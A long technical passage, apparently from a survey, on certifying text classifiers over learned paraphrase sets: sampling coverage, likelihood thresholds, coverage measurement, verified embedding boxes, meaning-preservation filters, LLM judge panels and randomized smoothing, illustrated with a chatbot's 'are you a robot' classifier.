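The list depends on luck. A sentence with probability one in ten thousand turns up in 1,000 samples with probability

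1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If a language model generates a particular text with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, two developers who each draw 1,000 samples have less than a 1% chance of both finding it. A developer would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding it.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much a list leaves out. It estimates the probability that the next sample will be new as f₁/n, where n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number that occurred exactly once. If 300 of 1,000 samples occurred once, that probability is about 30%. According to the guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the estimate of new content. Counting them separately is right for a perturbation set, though, because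 the developer is looking for new wordings.

A list of samples from an older translation model can miss much of the probability. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from models for six language directions. On held-out training data, the distinct translations covered between 16% and 58% of the probability on average. On separate test sets, all 1,000 samples were different for 42% to 87% of sentences, depending on the direction. For those sentences, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing probability is 100%.

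Current chat models produce much less varied text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. Training a model to follow instructions cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and from as high as 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. If it averaged 1.2 over 15 tokens, the output would be about as varied as an even choice among 15 sentences. A list of 1,000 samples might then be nearly complete, but only because the model writes so few of the wordings people use.

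### Why likelihood is a poor measure of meaning

The probability of a single output depends on how often the model produces that kind of output and on how many different outputs of that kind there are. Suppose a paraphraser copies the question unchanged 1% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 10,000 good rewordings. The copy is then about 100 times as probable as any single rewording. A copy is harmless, but a bad output that always takes the same form has the same advantage over each good rewording. Examples are a stock refusal to reword the question and "Yes, I am an AI", which answers the question instead of rewording it.

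Research on translation exposed this problem early. Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find the most probable German translation, under their model, of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was the empty string. Ordinary beam search never returned an empty translation, because it failed to find the most probable one.

Eikema and Aziz argue that the main problem is relying on the most probable output. When they drew 1,000 samples from their models for each test sentence, only 3% to 33% of sentences got any empty translations, and those sentences got about 1.2 on average. An empty output with probability 0.001 can still outrank every good translation if thousands of good translations split the probability among them. A threshold of τ = 0.001 would then include the empty string and exclude all the good translations.

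*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem. If a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations and the noise in the training data consists of 10 equally likely bad ones, the bad ones become the most probable outputs once noise exceeds a third of the data. With 2¹⁰⁰ good outputs and the same 10 bad ones, the threshold falls to about 8 in 10³⁰.

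They also ran exact searches on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, and found that its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Blocking the empty response doesn't necessarily uncover a good one. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that, with empty responses blocked, LLaMA-7B's most probable response to 17.2% of prompts was a LaTeX command for ending a block of code.

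Length normalisation doesn't solve this, because a copy is about as long as a good rewording. A 30-token copy with a total probability of one in a billion still averages about 0.5 per token. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports a related bias in newer models that choose among topic labels. With raw probability, Llama 3.1 picked short labels such as "Sports" too often. After normalisation it picked "Business & Finance" too often, since "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &". The paper's correction for label bias also helped the 70-billion-parameter version, so the larger model still had the problem.

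The same could happen with a polite phrase. Suppose "Are you a robot" has five tokens, counting the end of the text, each with probability 0.4, so their geometric mean is 0.4. Adding "if you don't mind me asking", with probability 0.2 for the first word and 0.99 for each of the other five, raises the mean to 0.57. The longer question passes a threshold of 0.5 and the shorter one doesn't, even though the phrase adds nothing to the meaning and the longer question is about a fifth as probable.

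Valid but unusual wordings are the hardest case. Suppose the model writes "r u a bot" once in 100,000 samples, but mistakenly writes "Do you like robots?" 1% of the time. Any probability threshold low enough to include the first sentence also includes the second, and could admit as many as 100,000 sentences. A prompted model tends to favour faithful rewordings, but its probabilities also depend on how common each wording is. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about facts. A false but plausible statement can be highly probable, because the training objective rewards agreement with the training text and has no term for truth.

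Likelihood is still useful for removing obvious failures. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) sampled 100 answers to each of 1,500 reasoning problems and concluded that probability works better as a minimum requirement than as something to maximise. For rewordings, that suggests applying a loose likelihood threshold and then checking meaning separately.

### Fixing the prompt, the settings and the model

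All four sets change if the prompt changes. "Reword this question politely" makes "r u a bot" very unlikely, while "Reword this as someone in a hurry would type it" may make it common. A developer who wants both styles can average the distributions from several prompts. With ten prompts, a sentence that has probability 0.01 under one of them has probability at least 0.001 under the average.

The prompt also affects how much of the output is a rewording. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) measured how often outputs contained only the translation, without added explanations or text in the wrong language, and found that the rate varied with both the model and the prompt. Any rule for stripping text such as "Here is a reworded version:" is therefore part of the set's definition.

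Sampling at temperature T raises each token probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a step has two options with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, lowering T from 1 to 0.7 cuts the rarer one to about 0.015. A rewording that needs the rarer option at three such steps becomes 40 times less likely, and its chance of appearing in 1,000 samples falls from 12% to 0.3%. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. Temperature doesn't change the top-k support, because it leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, but it can change the top-p support.

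A hosted model may change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted models for over four months and detected 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. The team also found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned token probabilities, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Through the other endpoints, a developer can't test whether a sentence is in a threshold set. Even when an endpoint returns probabilities, they vary between identical requests, so a sentence near the threshold may be in the set on one request and out of it on the next.

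Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable output either. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different responses, mainly because the server processed varying numbers of requests together, which changed the rounding. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 responses were identical. Short rewordings are probably less affected, since the original responses agreed on their first 102 tokens.

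A guarantee over "the paraphrases a language model would write" doesn't refer to a definite set. To define a threshold set or a sampling support, the developer has to record the exact weights, prompt, temperature, truncation, maximum length and clean-up rule, and keep the inference software fixed. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly limit their guarantees to the verified weights and prompts, a maximum length and temperature 1.

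A developer using a hosted model has too little control over it, so the practical choice is to save the list of samples. A certificate over the saved sentences stays valid after the provider replaces the model, but it doesn't cover any new rewordings. With open weights, the developer can also list and save the threshold set for several prompts, so anyone judging the certificate can read every sentence it covers.

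## Measuring how many real rewordings the set covers

To find which rewordings are missing from a saved list, the developer needs rewordings that people wrote and that were not used to build the set, because reading the list shows only what it contains. Testing the necessary subset property then means checking, for each held-out pair (x, x̃), whether S(x) contains x̃ or something close to it. Coverage is the share of pairs that pass.

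### From image errors to text measures

Wong and Kolter measure three errors on held-out images: the error at the encoder's mean code (moved to the edge of the ball if it lies outside), the error after a gradient search starting from that code, and the average error over random codes. Each error has a rough counterpart for text.

| Image measure | Text counterpart | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
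| Encoder error | Exact hit rate: the share of human rewordings that the generator reproduces word for word | Treats one different comma as a complete miss |
| Error after gradient search | Distance from the human rewording to the nearest of n generated ones | Depends on n and on the distance, and the nearest sentence may have another label |
| Expected error | Probability of the human rewording under forced decoding | May be high for a sentence outside the set, or low for one inside it |

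The developer can compute the hit rate for a CVAE by greedily decoding the encoder's mean code, and for a saved list by looking up each sentence once. Only an exact hit shows that a certificate covers the sentence the person wrote. The developer may ignore capitals and punctuation in the comparison if the classifier ignores them too. Otherwise "are you a robot" and "Are you a robot?" are different inputs, and a certificate for one does not cover the other.

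The distance to the nearest of n rewordings can only fall as n grows, so two generators are comparable only at the same n.

In forced decoding, the developer feeds the model a human rewording one token at a time and records the probability the model gives each token. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) uses this method to score translations against a human reference. In its example, the input is "Hello world" and the model gives the two words of "Hi world" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, so the whole output has a probability of 0.18 and the geometric mean is 0.42. If a set is defined by a likelihood threshold, this one calculation shows whether the rewording belongs to it.

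If the model uses a latent code, the developer has to average the probability of a rewording over many codes. Suppose one code in 100 gives the human rewording a probability of 0.5 and the rest give it almost none. The average is about 0.005, but a random sample of five codes, the number Wong and Kolter use for images, would leave out that one code 95% of the time.

Thompson and Post also scored human rewordings, using news sentences with two independent human translations into English. One of the models they compared, a paraphraser trained on about 50 million back-translated pairs, gave its own best outputs an average log-probability of −0.50 per token and the second human translation −2.25. In natural logarithms, those are typical token probabilities of 0.61 and 0.11. Over 20 tokens, the human translation is about 10¹⁵ times less probable. A normalised threshold of 0.5 would therefore admit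 the model's typical output and exclude the typical human translation. A larger multilingual model gave the human translations almost the same score, −2.19.

### A failed search does not prove absence

In the image results, measured coverage can depend heavily on the search. For the moved and rotated digits, gradient search lowers the error from the encoder's 0.29 to 0.11. For the lighting photographs, it lowers the error from 0.019 to 0.006. At the highest resolution, the encoder error is three times as large, at 0.060, but the search lowers it to 0.009, so the generator handles large images better than the encoder error alone suggests.

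A weak search can also distort comparisons between generators. On the corrupted photographs, the encoder error is 0.005 for the generator trained from clean originals and 0.019 for the one trained only on corrupted pairs, nearly four times as much. After the search, the errors are 0.006 and 0.007.

The search is harder for text because the observed rewording may occupy a small region of the latent ball that neither the encoder nor the gradient steps reach. Sampling can also miss a rewording that the model rarely produces, even with many samples.

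It helps to report the share of rewordings found in the set, the share proved to be outside it, and the share left undecided because the search failed to find them. The undecided share is zero for a saved list or a likelihood threshold, but it may be most of the data for a latent ball. Counting failed searches as misses can only understate coverage, which is the safer error for someone relying on a certificate.

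### The choice of distance can decide the result

When exact matches are rare, the developer has to decide how close a match must be to count. Thompson and Post compare three scores for variants of "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid": BLEU, the similarity of sentence embeddings, and their paraphraser's average log-probability per token. Higher is better for all three.

| Variant | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Paraphraser score |
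|---|---|---|---|
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | 41.1 | 0.918 | −0.57 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | 78.3 | 0.957 | −1.06 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | 35.5 | 0.989 | −1.43 |

Suppose the Madrid sentence is the held-out rewording and the developer requires an embedding similarity of 0.95. A set whose closest member names Berlin passes, and a set whose closest member is the correct paraphrase fails. With the paraphraser's score and a cut-off of −0.8, the set with the correct paraphrase passes and the Berlin set fails.

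Thompson and Post noticed that the paraphraser's score penalises added information more than missing information, so they score each pair in both directions and take the average. This matters for pairs such as "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a nice robot?", where one direction adds a word and the other drops it. The scoring model should also be separate from the generator, because otherwise a weakness in the generator could also affect the score. The developer can choose the cut-off using pairs that people have judged, and should report the exact hit rate beside the approximate one.

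### How many rewordings one sentence has

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to write down every correct English translation of a sentence. Their annotators typed alternatives for short phrases and combined them into a network where each path is a complete sentence. In one example, an annotator allows "the approval rate" or "the level of approval", followed by "was close to zero" or "was practically zero". A second annotator allows "the approval rate" or "the approval level", followed by "was close to zero" or "was about equal to zero". Kept separate, the two annotators' phrases give seven different sentences. Mixing them gives nine, including "the approval level was practically zero", which neither annotator's phrases could produce alone.

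They did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. When all the annotators' phrases were combined, the median network contained 2.1 × 10¹¹ sentences for Arabic and 8.5 × 10¹¹ for Chinese. Short questions surely have far fewer rewordings, but with counts this large, the exact hit rate is a poor measure for long text. A perfect paraphraser that chose evenly among 2.1 × 10¹¹ sentences would have about five chances in a billion of including a given human version in 1,000 samples.

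Even these networks, with their billions of sentences, did not contain every human translation. Turning an independent human translation into the nearest path in the network took edits averaging 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits came from small variations the networks left out, such as an optional "the", "this" in place of "that", or a different spelling. Dreyer and Marcu found this "somewhat disappointing".

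An advantage of a network over a list of samples is that a program can find the true nearest path among billions. The search took about 30 milliseconds per sentence for one annotator's network, but building the network took two to two and a half hours per sentence. A developer could spend that long on each of a few dozen important questions, but not on every question in a whole dataset.

### Splitting the data

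A coverage figure describes only the kind of rewording in the test, so the split between training and test data matters as much as the measure. Three splits are worth making:

- **By source sentence.** All rewordings of one source belong on the same side. If "Are you a robot?" has five rewordings and four are in the training data, the fifth is an easy test. In a corpus like Quora's, where one question may appear in many pairs, the developer should first group all the questions that pairs connect and then split the groups.
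- **By writer.** Gros and colleagues' grammar missed more than half of the positive messages from new crowd workers. It would have done much better on messages from the people whose wording had gone into it.
- **By origin.** If a language model wrote the training pairs, the test needs rewordings from somewhere else. A saved list might contain 95% of the next 1,000 samples from the same model and only 20% of what users type. The 95% would measure how repetitive the model is.

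The pairs that set the radius can't also measure coverage, because the maximum rule puts all their mean codes inside the ball. If 999 pairs set the radius, a new pair from the same source has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside it, because each of the 1,000 pairs is equally likely to have the largest norm. Wong and Kolter's generator trained only on corrupted pairs has a radius of 28, but they report a largest norm of 29.57 on the test images. Even when a code is inside the ball, the decoder may not turn it into the right sentence, so the developer still has to check the output.

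### How far language models are from real users

Recent studies comparing real users with language models that play the user in a conversation suggest that the split by origin makes a large difference. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behaviour and that of real users. Combining two simulators with complementary behaviour narrowed the gap somewhat.

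Much of the difference is in tone. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that real users write more directly and emotionally than models, which default to polite, formal phrasing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that simulators are also wordier and volunteer more details. A simulator may give a full name, an email address and an order number where a customer would write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". A perturbation set built from such a model would probably contain "Could you please tell me whether I am speaking with a machine?" but not "ur a bot arent u".

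Training on real users' messages helps a model vary its wording. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of conversations, varied its vocabulary more than a prompted GPT-4o did for the same intent. The Sim2Real study still found a gap between UserLM-8b and people, with the model using nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message.

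*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) measures coverage by grouping real users by behaviour and calculating the share of groups that contain at least one simulated user. A developer could adapt this measure for paraphrases. For the chatbot, the groups might be direct questions, questions about being a person, idioms, text-message spelling and hostile remarks. This measure is less strict than requiring exact hits, but it counts a group with one match as much as a group with hundreds. If the set has matches in four of the five groups and 60% of real messages belong to the fifth, group coverage is 80% but message coverage is at most 40%.

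None of these studies measures how many human rewordings of a single sentence a generator can produce, so they indicate what a set is likely to miss but not how much it misses.

### What 300 pairs without a miss prove

Suppose the developer tests 300 independent pairs and the set contains every human rewording. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

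p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994,

so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/n, which means that a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 pairs. With three misses in 300, the observed rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 2.6%.

Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions make 300 pairs, but if the set tends to contain either all or none of a question's rewordings, the test has only about 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%. The same problem arises if 30 people write ten rewordings each.

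The bound also holds only for pairs from the same source as the test pairs. If a fifth of real messages use text-message spelling and the test has none, the set could miss almost 21% of messages overall, even with a bound of 1% on the rest. And because the bound is an average over questions, the set might contain every rewording of 99% of questions and none for the other 1%, which are the questions someone trying to fool the chatbot would look for.

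### Counting rewordings inside verified regions

Casadio and colleagues measure coverage together with verification, using the chatbot questions. They embed a question and several altered versions of it as vectors of 30 numbers, then enclose the vectors in a hyper-rectangle, a box that extends from the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate. They rotate the axes beforehand to make the boxes tighter. A deterministic verifier then checks the classifier on each box. They also generate new variants and measure the share that falls inside any box, which they call generalisability.

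Here, testing whether a message's vector lies inside a box takes 30 comparisons and gives a definite answer. If the vector is inside a verified box, the proof applies to the message, even if nobody has seen it before. Counting a message as covered if its vector lies in any box also suits a deployed chatbot, because users' messages arrive without labels for the questions they reword.

The table shows results for 3,400 questions. ERAN is an incomplete verifier, so its percentages may be too low. Marabou, a complete verifier, proves more.

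| Regions | Regions verified | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|
| Small cubes, 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% (ERAN) | 1.95% |
| Larger cubes, 0.05 in each direction | 1.79% (Marabou) | 38.47% |
| Boxes around word-level edits | 11.69% (Marabou) | 47.67% |
| The same boxes, after adversarial training on them | 45.12% (Marabou) | 47.67% |
| One region around all the questions | 0% (ERAN) | 50.91% |

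The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no new variants. The single large region contains the most variants, but ERAN could not verify it. The boxes are a better compromise because their shape follows the edits. They have about the same average volume as the larger cubes but contain more variants and are easier to verify. The single region is about 10¹⁹ times larger than an average box but adds only three percentage points of coverage.

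The 47.67% is the share of variants that fall inside any of the 3,400 boxes, although Casadio and colleagues describe it as the share inside verified boxes. The verifier proved fewer than half of the boxes, even after adversarial training. If the variants are spread evenly over the boxes, only about 21% of all variants have a guarantee.

A program made 144,500 of the new variants by applying simple edits to the same 3,400 questions, such as inserting a letter ("Are yovu a robot?") or repeating a word, so they aren't rewordings in the usual sense. Some of these edits are of the same types that defined the boxes. The test therefore doesn't split the data by source sentence or by origin. It measures how well the boxes cover new slips in known questions, but doesn't show whether they contain a rewording such as "Are you flesh and blood?"

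A later experiment in the same paper adds rewordings by the language model Vicuna and counts only the variants inside verified boxes. In the best result for the chatbot questions, verified boxes contained 21.65% of 44,013 variants, and 21.89% of boxes were verified. For a dataset of medical questions, they contained 70.6% of 15,530 variants, and 73.47% of boxes were verified. Both totals equal the number of variants generated to build the boxes, so the experiment appears to test the boxes on the same sentences used to build them. That would explain why the two percentages are so close, since a box contains the sentences that define it and the share of sentences inside verified boxes therefore roughly follows the share of boxes verified.

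A fairer test would take little work, because the data already exist. The developer could embed the positive messages among the 370 that Gros and colleagues collected from new crowd workers, and count how many fall inside a verified box.

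## Checking that members of the set keep meaning and label

A perturbation set can contain every held-out rewording and still include sentences that aren't rewordings. For images, such extra members are often harmless, since a blurred picture of a frog still shows a frog. In text, changing one word can reverse the label. In one example from *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which turned a negative text into a positive one.

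### Same meaning or same label

A reworded sentence can keep its label but not its meaning, as when "Are you a robot?" becomes "Am I speaking with a person?" The reverse happened in one of the pairs that Casadio and colleagues examined. The original ends "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" and the altered version ends "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two as close in meaning but said that the second no longer had the original's label, presumably because "you" had become "it".

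A certificate depends on the label, so a developer has to check that members of the set keep it. Similarity of meaning is a proxy for this, and often a stricter test. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants labelled 72% of altered texts correctly but rated how well the texts kept their meaning at only 2.11 out of 4.

### What two annotators found

Casadio and colleagues had two people judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences, 160 from the chatbot data and 130 from a set of medical queries. Some alterations were rule-based edits to letters or words, and the rest were rewordings by Vicuna. The table gives the first annotator's answers, then the second's.

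| Altered sentences | Number | Label kept | Label wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, rule-based | 110 | 88%, 85% | 1%, 5% | 11%, 10% |
| Chatbot, Vicuna | 50 | 78%, 70% | 20%, 24% | 2%, 6% |
| Medical, rule-based | 80 | 90%, 97.5% | 0%, 0% | 10%, 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 50 | 88%, 74% | 4%, 0% | 8%, 26% |

The rewordings that make a learned set useful are therefore the most likely to be wrong. Vicuna's failures on the chatbot questions were mostly clear errors, while its failures on the medical queries were mostly cases where the annotators were unsure. Each Vicuna figure comes from only 50 sentences, so a measured 70% is consistent with a true rate between about 56% and 81%.

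The annotators also disagreed about which sentences had kept their label, with an intraclass correlation of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coding may explain part of this, because the researchers scored "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3, which makes "yes" against "unsure" a larger disagreement than "yes" against "no". But the task is also hard. Casadio and colleagues ask whether "what is your favorite food" should make a chatbot disclose that it is a machine, and reasonable people could answer either way. Any error rate for a perturbation set is also uncertain, because nobody has a more reliable standard than human judgement.

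### Verified regions that contain wrong sentences

Casadio and colleagues' boxes enclose every altered version of a question, including those whose meaning has changed, such as Vicuna's "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about being human. A verifier can still prove that the classifier labels every point in a box containing such a version "question about identity".

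The verifier can't detect the problem because it works only with vectors and the classifier's equations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a benchmark of boxes built by this method, and the benchmark's description treats the altered sentences as preserving meaning.

To measure the problem, Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error. Let S₁, …, S_l be regions meant for one class, and V the vectors of test sentences from other classes. Then

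embedding error = (number of regions Sᵢ that contain at least one vector in V) / l.

The highest value they found was 3 boxes out of 3,400 (0.09%) for the chatbot questions and zero for the medical queries. They conclude that the problem exists but is not severe.

That conclusion is too optimistic for two reasons. The rate appears to be the number of wrong sentences in verified boxes divided by the number of all boxes. Dividing instead by the about 744 boxes that the verifier had proved gives about 0.4%. More importantly, V contains only altered versions of negative messages. It therefore excludes Vicuna's failed rewording about taking pleasure in conversation, which came from a positive message but still helped to define a box.

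We can estimate how many boxes contain such a sentence. Vicuna supplied about four rewordings per question, and the annotators judged at least 20% of the sampled ones to have the wrong label. If errors were independent, about 59% of the boxes (1 − 0.8⁴) would contain at least one before any filtering. Errors probably cluster on difficult questions, which would lower the figure, but it seems very unlikely to fall to 0.09%.

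How much a wrong member matters depends on the classifier's job. If a chatbot discloses that it is a machine when nobody asked, the user is at worst mildly puzzled, and Casadio and colleagues consider such mistakes tolerable. But if a region meant to contain only safe requests includes a dangerous one, a proof that the classifier accepts everything in the region also guarantees that it accepts the dangerous request.

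### Searching for the worst member

A developer can start by running the attack already used to test the classifier and having a person inspect the results. This quickly finds invalid members that would make a good classifier fail certification.

This search misses invalid members that the classifier wrongly gives the same label as the original, such as "Are you a doctor?" labelled as a question about identity. The developer therefore needs another search for the members that a separate model rates as least faithful to x.

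A developer can remove a bad sentence from a saved list without affecting the others. The simplest way to exclude a bad output from a latent ball is to shrink the radius, but this excludes many other outputs too. If the ball has a radius of 10 and the bad output's code has a norm of 6, the radius has to drop below 6, and the set loses every rewording whose code has a norm between 6 and 10.

### Entailment in both directions

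An entailment model estimates how likely it is that one sentence implies another. It is run in both directions because the original doesn't imply details that the rewording adds, and the rewording doesn't imply details that it drops. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires a score of at least 0.75 in each direction. *VWEN* (2026), which describes a Vietnamese paraphrasing model, requires 0.80.

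Evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) found that an entailment model could identify which statements a sentence contains, but that embedding similarity was about the same whether or not the sentence contained the statement. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested whether an entailment model could separate faithful rewordings of instructions from edits that changed their meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the model scored 0.83 on the first collection but only 0.53 on a second collection written in a separate session. The second collection had just 40 items, so the true score could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71.

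The check also discards good rewordings. In *VWEN*, the entailment model was wrong about roughly half of the pairs it marked as having drifted in both directions. If it marks 200 of 1,000 rewordings this way, deleting them all loses about 100 valid ones.

Literal entailment is too strict for the chatbot, but a developer could test whether each message implies a description of the label, such as "The user wants to know whether they are talking to a machine". The test should reject "Are you a doctor?" and accept "Are you flesh and blood?", but the developer would have to check on labelled messages that it does.

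### Similarity thresholds

The filter that takes the least compute embeds both sentences and accepts the pair if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, exceeds a cut-off. It catches rewordings that change the topic, but often misses small changes that reverse the meaning, because the score depends heavily on shared words.

In Frias's data, a reversed instruction shared on average about 72% of its words with the original, while a faithful complete rewrite shared about 6%. Frias tested a deployed filter meant to flag any rewrite with a similarity below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 changes in meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96. No other cut-off worked much better with that embedding model, but some stronger models did much better when the reversals shared as many words with the original as the paraphrases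 did. The collections are small and had one annotator.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* reports a more general limit on distance cut-offs. It used GPT-5 to write 25 rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions. For about 70% of the questions, some valid rewording was at least as far from the original as the nearest meaning-changing edit, so no cut-off could separate the two groups, even one chosen for that question alone. A suitable cut-off did exist for each of 64 longer paragraphs. "Are you a robot?" is a short question, so it may have the same problem.

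Filtering can reduce coverage. With a cut-off of 0.6, Casadio and colleagues' filter kept 99% of the word-level edits to positive chatbot questions but only 67% of Vicuna's rewordings. Their annotators had rejected or doubted 22% to 30% of Vicuna's sentences, so the filter may remove roughly the right number, but nobody checked whether it removes the right ones. With two larger embedding models, the filter kept 79% and 82% of the rewordings, so coverage also depends on the choice of model.

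Filtering made the boxes smaller and raised the share that the verifier could prove from 15.9% to 21.9%. The number of altered negative messages inside verified boxes also rose, from 72 to 101, probably because there were more verified boxes. A higher verified share after filtering therefore doesn't show that the filter removed the sentences it should.

### Panels of model judges

A language model can judge directly whether a rewording keeps the label, for example whether the chatbot should confirm that it is a machine in reply to both messages. It can catch a change from "you" to "it" that a similarity score would miss. Current practice often combines language-model judges with entailment checks. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini writes the rewordings, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini must both accept them, and they must then pass an entailment check in both directions.

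*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges to validate the variants GPT-5 generated. The lowest agreement between any two judges was 0.887 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges were consistent with one another, but they could all be making the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often that happens, using entailment questions with 100 human labels each. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

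k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and by the same formula three would be worth about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they still disagreed with the human majority on 9.1% of questions. A third of the sample consisted of questions on which people themselves disagreed most, so the error rate on clear rewordings should be lower. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar result on other tasks, with ten judges worth about 3.5.

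Adding a second judge can shrink the set. Faghih and colleagues began with one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and kept an average of 8.44 rewordings of each question in a set of school mathematics problems. Requiring GPT-5 to agree cut this to 7.30, and requiring GPT-5.4-mini instead cut it to 4.37. Agreement with human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%, though Faghih and colleagues don't specify which second judge the higher figure is for.

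To compare the panels, we assume that these percentages are the share of kept rewordings that are valid, and that 97.7% applies to both panels. The single judge then leaves about 0.64 invalid rewordings per question. Adding GPT-5 removes about 0.47 of them and loses 0.67 valid ones. Adding GPT-5.4-mini removes about 0.54 and loses 3.5 valid ones. A stricter panel may therefore discard many valid rewordings for each additional invalid one it removes.

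### Auditing a sample by hand

People should read a random sample of what remains, and the wording of the question strongly affects their ratings. *Is BERT Really Robust?* asked raters whether TextFooler's altered texts were similar to the originals, and the average rating was 0.91 out of 1 for movie reviews. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked whether each change preserved the meaning, and only 22% to 24% of the same attack's changes scored above "somewhat agree". Raters who compare two long texts may not notice a few changed words. Morris and colleagues recommend asking about the changes explicitly and requiring an average of at least 4 out of 5. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) gives raters separate tasks for meaning and label, which also suits the chatbot.

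Checking a random sample can only bound the share of invalid members, just as it can only bound the share of missed rewordings. If 300 random members contain no errors, the bound is again about 1%, so a set of a million sentences could still contain nearly 10,000 invalid ones. If the set is a saved list of 1,000 sentences, people can read them all.

Requiring raters to agree also reduces coverage. The two annotators accepted 78% and 70% of Vicuna's chatbot rewordings, so keeping only those that both accepted would leave between 48% and 70%, depending on how much their choices overlap.

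### The filter becomes part of the set

Let F(x, x′) be 1 if the filter accepts x′ as a rewording of x, and 0 otherwise. The certificate then covers

S_F(x) = { x′ in S(x) : F(x, x′) = 1 }.

Suppose a generator produces 900 valid rewordings and 100 invalid ones, and the filter wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones and wrongly accepts 20% of the invalid ones. The filtered set then has 810 valid rewordings and 20 invalid ones. A certificate for this set does not cover the 90 valid rewordings that were rejected, and it may guarantee wrong answers on the 20 invalid ones.

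Errors that the filter and classifier share are especially hard to notice. If both treat "Are you a nice robot?" as equivalent to "Are you a robot?", the sentence stays in the set, the classifier gives it the required label, and certification succeeds without producing a counterexample. This could easily happen if the same language model filters the rewordings and labels the classifier's training data.

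The developer should also finalize the filter before testing the classifier. Someone who reviews only the sentences the classifier fails on will remove the invalid members that lower the certified percentage and leave those that raise it. Reviewers should judge a mix of failed and passed sentences without knowing which is which.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* lists the correctness of the paraphrase families among the certificate's assumptions, under the name "ParaphraseOracle". It calls for the deployer to keep human-checkable evidence for that assumption, state which inputs it applies to, and re-evaluate it every quarter and whenever the paraphrasing model changes. For a filtered set, the record should also include the filter's model, prompt and cut-offs, because changing any of them changes which sentences the certificate covers.

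## Smoothing with paraphrase noise and reading the certificate

After fixing the generator, radius and filter, a developer can try to use randomized smoothing to certify the classifier over the resulting set. But with a learned set, the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one that runs when a user sends a message, and this difference is hard to eliminate for rewordings.

### Smoothing over latent codes

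Wong and Kolter follow the smoothing procedure of Cohen and colleagues but add the noise to the latent code instead of the image. For an input x, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw 100 codes from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, decode each one together with x, and classify the outputs. The most frequent label becomes the candidate.
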